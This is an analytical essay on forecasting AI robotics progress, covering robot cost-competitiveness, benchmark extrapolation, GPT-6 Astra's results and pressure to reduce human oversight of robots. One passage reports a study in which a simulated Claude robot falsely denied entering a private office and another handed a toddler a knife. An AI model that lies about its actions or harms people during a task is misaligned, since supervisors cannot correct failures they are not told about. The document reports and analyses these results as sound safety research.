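
The study covered around 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks, and weighted them by working time and employment, as 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, reports. The researchers used Claude, among other things, to judge what robots can do, according to Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter*. Physical tasks take up 46% of working time and robots can do 74% of that, so their share of all working time is

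0.46 × 0.74 = 34%

But much of this work would have to move to a place built for the robot. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) gives the shares at the study's different levels:

| Level | Where a robot can do the task | Share of physical work |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nowhere yet | 26.3% |
| E1 | A place built for the robot, such as an assembly line | 49.8% |
| E2 and E3 | An orderly workplace such as a warehouse (E2), or even an unpredictable place such as a street (E3) | 23.9% |

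The last figure is 100% minus the first two. Robots could therefore do about a quarter of physical work, or 11% of all working time, without a purpose-built environment.

This also explains why Anthropic finds that robots do most physical tasks while Rivière and Denain find that most manipulation is still in the lab. A task counts towards the three-quarters even if a robot can do it only on an assembly line, whereas several of Epoch AI's tasks require the robot to work with new objects or in new homes.

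The researchers compared a worker's yearly pay with the yearly cost of replacing that worker with robots. For hand packers, the robots cost $45,400 and the worker $49,000. For welders, cleaners and dishwashers, the robots cost roughly four to six times as much as the workers. A robot may be able to weld, but other machines would have to move large parts, climb ladders and inspect the work.

The 0.3% is a share of all working time, so the right comparison is with 34%, not 74%. Robots are the cheaper option for less than 1% of the work they can do (0.3 / 34 = 0.9%).

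Even this comparison is not exact, because the 34% is a total of individual tasks, while the cost examples are for whole jobs. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year and spends a third of their time on each of three tasks. A robot could do one of them for $15,000 a year, but the machines for the other two would cost $100,000 each. Replacing the whole job would cost $215,000, so it would count as uncompetitive, even though the first robot alone would do $20,000 of work for $15,000. If the study costed every occupation this way, it may have missed some tasks that companies could automate profitably.

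Even the packing result may be optimistic if the $45,400 cost doesn't already include help with failures. The robot saves $3,600 a year, which buys about 35 minutes of a packer's time per working day, enough for around 18 interventions of two minutes each. With 4,000 picks a day, the robot would then need a success rate of about 99.6% to stay cheaper than the packer.

Low pay also makes it harder for robots to pass the cost test. Workers in the jobs most exposed to robots earn $22.88 an hour, compared with $52.97 in unexposed jobs, so replacing a worker in an exposed job saves less.

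### The forty-year estimate

Anthropic estimates that the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices keep falling at their past rate, about 3% a year. Over 40 years, that would leave prices at

0.97⁴⁰ = 30%

of today's level, a fall of 70%. A 20% fall, which would take about seven years at this rate, would raise the share only to 0.8%.

Some prices have fallen much faster. The average cost of a humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. That is slightly more than the 70% drop that Anthropic's trend predicts over 40 years. This doesn't mean robots will take over 10% of work by 2028, since the average may have fallen partly because Unitree sold more small models, and the robot is only part of the cost of an installation. But the 40-year estimate depends heavily on the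 3% annual price decline. If prices fell by 10% a year, the same drop would take less than 12 years.

### Where general-purpose language models fit in

Almost none of this evidence involves a general-purpose language model in control of a robot. PhAIL tested trained policies. Anthropic's index covers any autonomous machine, including self-driving taxis. In Epoch AI's report, commercially deployed robots mostly use purpose-built systems, and robots doing harder manipulation tasks mostly use networks trained for robots. Language models play a supporting role. For example, Figure's robots use OpenAI's models to track their progress through a task.

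Rivière and Denain wrote before GPT-6 Astra, and language models have since beaten trained policies in several tests. But those tests measured success on a benchmark, often with the simulator paused, so they are weak evidence of how a robot would perform over a working day. Apple's AMP1 needed 91 seconds per object when it put a cube and a banana into a bowl. At that pace it would move about 300 objects in a shift, not 4,000. A language model that writes a program in advance could avoid this delay, but nobody seems to have published measurements of such programs over thousands of repetitions of real work.

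Someone also has to find out when the robot has failed. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely and honestly when given the situations as text. But when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so failure rates in normal use should be lower. Still, a false report can do more damage than a dropped item, because the supervisor doesn't know there is anything to fix.

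## Forecasting from the dates at which baselines were passed

According to Anthropic, one purpose of Drone-Bench is to use the progress of past models to project what future ones will be able to do. If each part of a job has its own progress curve, a forecaster can project a date for each part and use those dates to get a rough date for the whole job. Drone-Bench is a useful test of this method because newer models were tested on it within about two months of the July results.

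### The procedure and what it assumes

1. Find two dates for each part of the job: the first crossing, and the reliable crossing, when a model's average run reaches the baseline. First crossings tend to come early through luck, so a forecast of useful work should start from the reliable ones. This assumes that every model took the same test, and that a program as good as the baseline is good enough for the job.

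2. Take the latest reliable crossing as the earliest date for the whole job. This assumes that the job needs every part and that no other method avoids the slowest one.

3. Add time for integration, in which engineers or models get the parts to work on each other's real output. This assumes that the job demands nothing the separate tests left out.

4. Add time for deployment, which includes safety approval, proving reliability over thousands of runs, and getting the cost down. This assumes that someone wants to pay for the result.

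If Rᵢ is the date of the reliable crossing for part *i*, *I* the time for integration and *D* the time for deployment, the forecast is

T = max(R₁, …, Rₙ) + I + D

Uncertainty about the parts tends to push this date back. Suppose two parts remain, and models have a 50% chance of reliably passing the baseline on each by March 2027. The chance that they pass both by then is only 25% if progress on the two parts is independent, but it could be as high as 50% if the same improvement in models drives both. Drone-Bench had two parts left in July 2026, when Fable 5's average run fell short on Reconstruct and one other sub-task.

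### Extrapolating from 47%

The best Reconstruct score in July 2026 was about 47% of the baseline. A curve needs at least one earlier point, so suppose the best model of July 2025 scored 20% (an invented value).

A straight line through the two scores rises by 27 points a year. It covers the remaining 53 points in 53 / 27 = 1.96 years and reaches the baseline in July 2028.

An S-curve rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a ceiling. The usual version is the logistic curve. If *s* is the score and *L* the ceiling, the ratio s / (L − s) grows by the same factor every year. With a ceiling of 150% of the baseline, the ratio was 20/130 = 0.154 in July 2025 and 47/103 = 0.456 in July 2026, so it grows by a factor of 2.97 a year. At the baseline it is 100/50 = 2. The time left is therefore

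ln(2 / 0.456) / ln(2.97) = 1.36 years

which gives November 2027. Other ceilings give very different dates, even though all the curves pass through the same two scores:

| Curve | First crossing | Reliable crossing, six months later |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve, ceiling 200% | September 2027 | March 2028 |
| S-curve, ceiling 150% | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| Straight line | July 2028 | January 2029 |
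| S-curve, ceiling 110% | September 2028 | March 2029 |
| S-curve, ceiling 101% | April 2030 | October 2030 |
| S-curve, ceiling 100% | Never | Never |

The ceiling depends on how good the baseline is. If Andon Labs' reference map scored 0.8 on a scale whose maximum is 1, no model could exceed 125% of the baseline. If the reference map were nearly perfect, the ceiling would be just above 100%, and the last few points before it would take the longest to gain. A forecaster should therefore find out the highest possible score before choosing a curve.

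The forecast depends just as much on the earlier score. If the best model of July 2025 had scored 35% instead of 20%, the straight line would reach the baseline in December 2030.

The six-month lag in the last column is also a weak estimate, because it comes from one stretch of progress on the sub-tasks that models found easier. The lag for Reconstruct may differ.

### The September result

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By 21 September, Bloj had reported that the model had passed all five baselines. If that is right, even the earliest date in the table was a year too late.

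The invented score didn't cause this, because no gradual curve through the earlier models' scores would have led to a forecast of September. A straight line from 47% in mid-July to 100% in mid-September rises by 26.5 points a month and would have been at zero in late May.

The result rests on press reports that don't quite agree, but Astra also showed a jump in spatial abilities elsewhere. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces roboticists' interest in Astra to OpenAI's demonstrations of 3D modelling, which included models of a house and a car transmission.

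DrivingBench, an independent test with a real Toyota Corolla, showed a similar gap. Four models each had up to three attempts at a course of cones in an empty car park. According to Auto.cz's *Obecná AI poprvé odřídila skutečné auto do cíle*, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 6% of the course, Grok 4.6 reached 11% and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 45%. Astra reached 49% on its first attempt and finished on its second. It had detected that it was entering the bends too fast, so it cut its top speed from 1.5 to 0.8 metres a second and began turning earlier.

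A forecaster who draws a smooth line through a frontier curve assumes that its next steps will be about as high as the earlier ones. A better forecast would also give some probability to a single model closing the whole gap to the baseline. The forecaster could estimate that probability by counting how often a new model has raised the best score on any sub-task by more than half the baseline's score.

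Forecasters can then compare their probabilities with what happened, commonly using the Brier score. For an event that happens, the score is (1 − p)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave it, and lower is better. Someone who trusted the curves and gave a 2% chance of a Reconstruct crossing by the end of 2026 would score 0.96, close to the worst possible result, while someone who gave 25% would score 0.56.

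### From September to a working drone

With a first crossing in September 2026 and the same six-month lag, the reliable crossing of Reconstruct would come around March 2027. The other unreliable sub-task had its first crossing by July, so its reliable crossing would come by January 2027, and Reconstruct would still be the last to be crossed reliably.

Integration may have taken almost no time. El Colombiano's *El increíble alcance del GPT-6 Astra* describes Andon Labs' drone demonstration as Astra finding and following particular people. If Astra's own programs flew the drone throughout, which remains unclear, a complete flight came within weeks of the model's release. Even then, the flight would date only the first success at the integrated task, and there is a further gap between succeeding once and succeeding reliably.

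Deployment can take much longer than all the other steps. The roboticist Benjie Holson told Scientific American that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but that he could not buy a ride until 2024. Delivery drones have moved faster. KVIA's *Drone delivery sees AI take to the skies* (2026), a feature produced with the cloud company Nebius, reports that Bobby Healy had the idea for his company, Manna, in 2018. By July 2026 Manna had completed more than 250,000 deliveries, and Healy expected the leading companies to make a combined total of about 10 million that year.

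These delays apply to companies that need regulatory approval and paying customers. Someone who wanted to follow a person illegally would need neither, so the deployment time for misuse could be close to zero. A single forecast date for "drones that can follow people" would hide a difference of perhaps ten years between commercial use and misuse.

### Checking the slow skill on another test

If Astra passed Reconstruct because it is much better at working out the shape of a building, it should also do much better on other tests of that skill. The closest is *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025), in which models have to turn photographs of a flat into an accurate floor plan. Models see plenty of photographs in training, but this task requires them to infer how the rooms connect and to keep the scale consistent. The first version tested language models such as GPT-5 and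 Claude Opus 4, and image generators.

The second version tests only agents. According to Epoch AI, which republishes the scores, each agent works through 50 flats, with about 20 photographs of each, and can keep notes from one flat to the next. The scoring treats a floor plan as a network of rooms joined by doors. It compares this network, and features such as the number of rooms and doors, with those of the true plan, without using a language model as a judge.

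Epoch AI's chart puts a random answer at 0 and a perfect floor plan at 1. If the scaling is linear, the normalized score is

(raw score − random score) / (1 − random score)

so a raw score of 0.65 would become 0.5 if random answers scored 0.3. The chart shows anything below random as zero. This can mislead a forecaster, because a model that improves from far below random to slightly below it appears to make no progress. A line drawn from that false zero will be too shallow and will predict the crossing too late.

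People scored about 0.59 on some of the flats. Unlike Drone-Bench's baseline, this score measures human performance, but it is well short of perfect, so a model could pass it and still get many connections wrong.

Blueprint-Bench 2 also leaves out some things a drone needs. A plan gets the same score if the agent rotates or reflects it, so a mirror image of the flat can earn full marks. A drone that navigated by a mirrored map would turn left where it should turn right. The plans give only the relative sizes of rooms, but a drone has to know a doorway's position to within about 25 centimetres.

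If Astra's lead over Fable 5 on Blueprint-Bench 2 is as large as its reported lead on Reconstruct, models have probably improved at general spatial reasoning, and forecasters should expect them to pass the baselines on other map-based tasks soon. If the lead is small, Astra may have found or adapted better mapping software for the drone's videos. That would be just as useful to the drone but would be weaker evidence about other robots. Andon Labs built both benchmarks, so a third test from another group would be even more useful.

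### When there is a way around the slowest part

Taking the latest part as the earliest date for the whole job works only for one way of doing the job. If there are several ways, the earliest date is

min over methods of ( max over the parts of that method )

and a method that avoids the slowest part can bring the whole job forward by years.

Holson's household challenges for humanoid robots are the best example. He meant them partly as a prediction and tried to pick tasks that existing robots could not do with cameras, simple grippers and no sense of touch. He thought a robot would need to feel forces to turn a key in a lock or spread peanut butter, and touch sensors are expensive, delicate and far less developed than cameras.

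Physical Intelligence's robot did both tasks without force sensors. According to Holson, a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, lets the robot see forces indirectly. When the robot spreads peanut butter, it can see the knife bend and the bread squash.

Scientific American wrote that he had expected the challenges to take years, but he gave shorter estimates in the interview. He expected some of the easiest tasks to be solved in the first month or two, the silver and gold ones over the next six months, and the hardest after a year or a year and a half. Almost all of them were solved in about three months. He then shortened his forecast for useful home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. He gave no probabilities with either forecast, so it is hard to measure how badly the original one failed.

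A drone may be able to avoid Reconstruct in a similar way. MonoRace, a racing drone from Delft University of Technology, flew two laps of an 11-gate course in 16.56 seconds, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. It had one camera, a motion sensor and no preloaded map of the course. This shows that a drone can fly fast and accurately without first reconstructing a building. But MonoRace's control network trained on something like millions of attempts in simulation, and the course was marked by easily recognised white gates, which an office doesn't have.

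Astra's drive in the Corolla suggests another possible approach, since the model steered from camera pictures and telemetry without first building a map. But the car averaged only about 1.5 kilometres an hour, and a person walks at about 5, so a drone controlled this way would soon lose the person it was following.

### Why progress could be fast

The main argument for expecting fast progress is that general-purpose models got better at controlling robots without training for it. In Project Fetch, Opus 4.7 did most of the tasks quickly, less than a year after Opus 4.1 had failed. Ilie and colleagues attribute the gains to general scaling and stress that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics.

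Opus 4.7 also wrote 1,045 lines of code, about a tenth as many as the team with Claude, and much of it worked the first time. This suggests the model was better at choosing a method, which should help on other machines too.

If general scaling is responsible, robot skills will improve for as long as companies have other reasons to build better models. Software customers will pay for the progress, and robotics will benefit at almost no extra cost. Clark draws roughly this conclusion in *Import AI 466*, but he is a co-founder of Anthropic and so has an interest in it. Ilie and colleagues add that none of their tasks required low-level control.

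Trained policies have also been improving quickly. Clark describes a laundry-folding policy from the company Sunday, which reported 778 successful folds of nine types of garment and a success rate of 99.1%, or about seven failures in 785 attempts. Sunday planned to put its robots in family homes that autumn. The figure is the company's own, and success rates were lower on complicated clothes such as blouses, but 99.1% is much closer to what regular work requires than the 95% that Physical Intelligence had reached on T-shirts and shorts.

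General-purpose models could also speed up the development of trained policies. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to create simulated environments and training data. Progress would then not depend on a slow language model ever controlling a robot itself.

Speed may also improve without a new model. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes an experiment in which the group Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. New control software let Astra change the speed of movements and send several commands at once. Successes rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average AI processing cost fell from $164.34 to $12.72 per attempt. Ten attempts are too few to establish the success rate, but the savings in time and money are large.

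### Why progress could be slow

In Embody, no model made a humanoid stand up. A newer test shows that this result still matters but can easily make models look worse than they are. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated Unitree G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. The model practises each task five times, keeps only its notes and code, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes.

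A separate controller keeps the robot balanced, which no model in Embody managed to do. With this help, the best of the nine models, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0 out of 100, including partial credit. The original GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1. All nine got full marks for moving through a warehouse without disturbing the packages.

The results were much worse when the robot had to use its hands. According to Laurente-Ticong, no model put a single item of laundry into the washing machine, and the models placed a total of five dishes in 90 trials with a dishwasher. When a model did put a box on a shelf, the robot always pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers.

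This benchmark shows why a forecaster should look at the slowest part instead of the average. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Artificial Analysis published the scores on 25 November, so the top Astra score rose by 24.9 points in at most 83 days. A straight line at that rate would reach 100 by early March 2027. But no model has put any items in the washing machine, so there is no trend from which to forecast a date for laundry. That date is unknown and probably later than the average suggests.

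GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes in 100 trials have the same problem. The model had perfect scores on the piano, abacus, conveyor and warehouse tasks. If a perfect score means ten successes in ten trials, these four tasks account for 40 of the 61 successes, and the model succeeded in only 21 of 60 trials on the other six.

Another reason for slow progress is the shortage of robot data. Text was already on the internet when companies began training language models, but somebody usually has to steer a robot to record a demonstration. Holson says a policy may need hundreds of demonstrations of one task, and each step towards handling new tables, lighting or socks seems to take about ten times as much data. At that rate, two days of recording becomes 20 days and then 200. A company can record faster by running many robots at once, but it has to buy them and pay their operators.

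Sunday partly disputes this. It claims that with a stronger pretrained model, a small amount of data from its own robots transfers to unfamiliar homes. The autumn trial in family homes should be a good test. If the robots keep failing in new homes until Sunday has recorded more data there, Holson's estimate will look about right. If they work in most homes from the start, the shortage of data will matter much less than it seems to now.

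Mistakes are also harder to undo when a robot is in contact with objects, and a humanoid can fall. Holson points out that a falling robot has to move its legs very quickly to recover, which takes enough energy to hurt someone nearby. He therefore favours wheels, which would avoid the hardest part of humanoid control.

Roboticists disagree about how much of this a better chat model can overcome. Of the researchers Williams interviewed, Chong Zhang thought one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movements. Zeyu Shen doubted that Astra would take over, because it is slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is too big to run on board a robot.

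It makes sense to forecast the two kinds of skill separately. On tasks that a model can solve by writing programs or planning routes, progress has recently been faster than forecast, and the next model could plausibly close a gap that is 50 points today. For tasks that depend on fingers and contact, improvement in chat models is a much less reliable guide. The dates at which models pass those baselines probably depend more on robot data and hardware, or on somebody finding a way around the problem.

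### Pressure to reduce human oversight

Anthropic thinks the date when a model reliably passes a baseline also matters because people may then push harder to cut human oversight as an unnecessary cost. Whether cutting it would save money depends on how many failures the human supervisor prevents.

An invented example shows how this works. A supervisor costs $30 an hour, watches 20 drone flights in that time and prevents 80% of failures, each of which would cost the company $50. If *f* is the share of flights that would fail, the supervisor saves

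20 × f × 0.8 × $50 = $800 × f

per hour. With a failure rate of 10% this is $80, so the supervisor is worth paying for. At 1% it is $8, and the company would save money by removing the supervisor. The break-even point is 3.75%. If each failure cost $50,000, perhaps because the drones fly over a crowd, it would be about one flight in 27,000.

The harm from a failure therefore matters as much as the model's reliability, and so does who suffers it. If a surveillance drone follows the wrong person, the harm falls mostly on that person, and the operator may lose nothing. The operator would then want to remove the supervisor well before it was reasonable. This is a strong argument for Anthropic's view that efficiency should not be the only consideration where safety and privacy are at stake.

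But this calculation does not depend on whether the model has passed a hand-built baseline. If the baseline fails on 10% of flights, a model that matches it also fails on 10%, and the supervisor still saves more than they cost. A company that had a supervisor for the hand-built program would have the same reason to keep one for the model's program. Passing the baseline removes the need for the engineers who would have written the hand-built program, so pressure to remove them could start then. Pressure to remove the supervisor should instead depend on how often the model's program fails.

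The same distinction limits Anthropic's analogy with coding agents. The approvals that programmers stopped giving were part of writing software. So were the approvals that a researcher gave for Opus 4.7's commands in Project Fetch, and people will probably stop giving those in robotics too. Watching a machine move among people is a different job, because nobody can undo a collision the way a programmer can usually undo a bad edit.

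The pressure to cut oversight could in one respect be stronger in robotics than in coding. A person can read and approve a few commands a minute, but a legged robot needs 83 a second. From the start, anyone who wants a fast robot has to give up approving each movement, so the only oversight left to cut is supervision of the whole task.

Delivery drones are some evidence against the argument. After more than 250,000 deliveries, people on the ground still supervise Manna's drones, even though the drones detect obstacles on their own. Drones are a better comparison than coding because a drone failure can hurt someone. But the number of drones per supervisor matters a lot, because a company can reduce oversight without removing anyone by going from one drone per supervisor to 20.

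Political pressure can also work in the opposite direction. Pearl (2026), in *Newsom Executive Order Contains Eyebrow-Raising AI Kill Switch Proposal*, reports that California's governor signed an order in September calling for an assessment of mandatory "kill switches" for the most advanced AI models, with independent checks that they work. The order is not specific to robots, and it does not yet require kill switches. A kill switch would also be of little use unless someone was watching closely enough to know when to use it.

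The claim that pressure will increase is hard to disprove, because a company can feel pressure and resist it. A more testable version is that companies will assign fewer people to each robot once models become reliable, unless the law stops them. Anthropic's argument would be weakened if failure rates fell a great deal over several years and companies free to cut supervision kept the same number of supervisors per robot. It would be strengthened if companies cut supervision soon after a published report that a model had passed a baseline, without first measuring how often their own robots failed. They would have reason to measure this. When Artificial Analysis gave the nine models it tested a dish to handle and told them it was fragile, seven broke it at least once, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest score.
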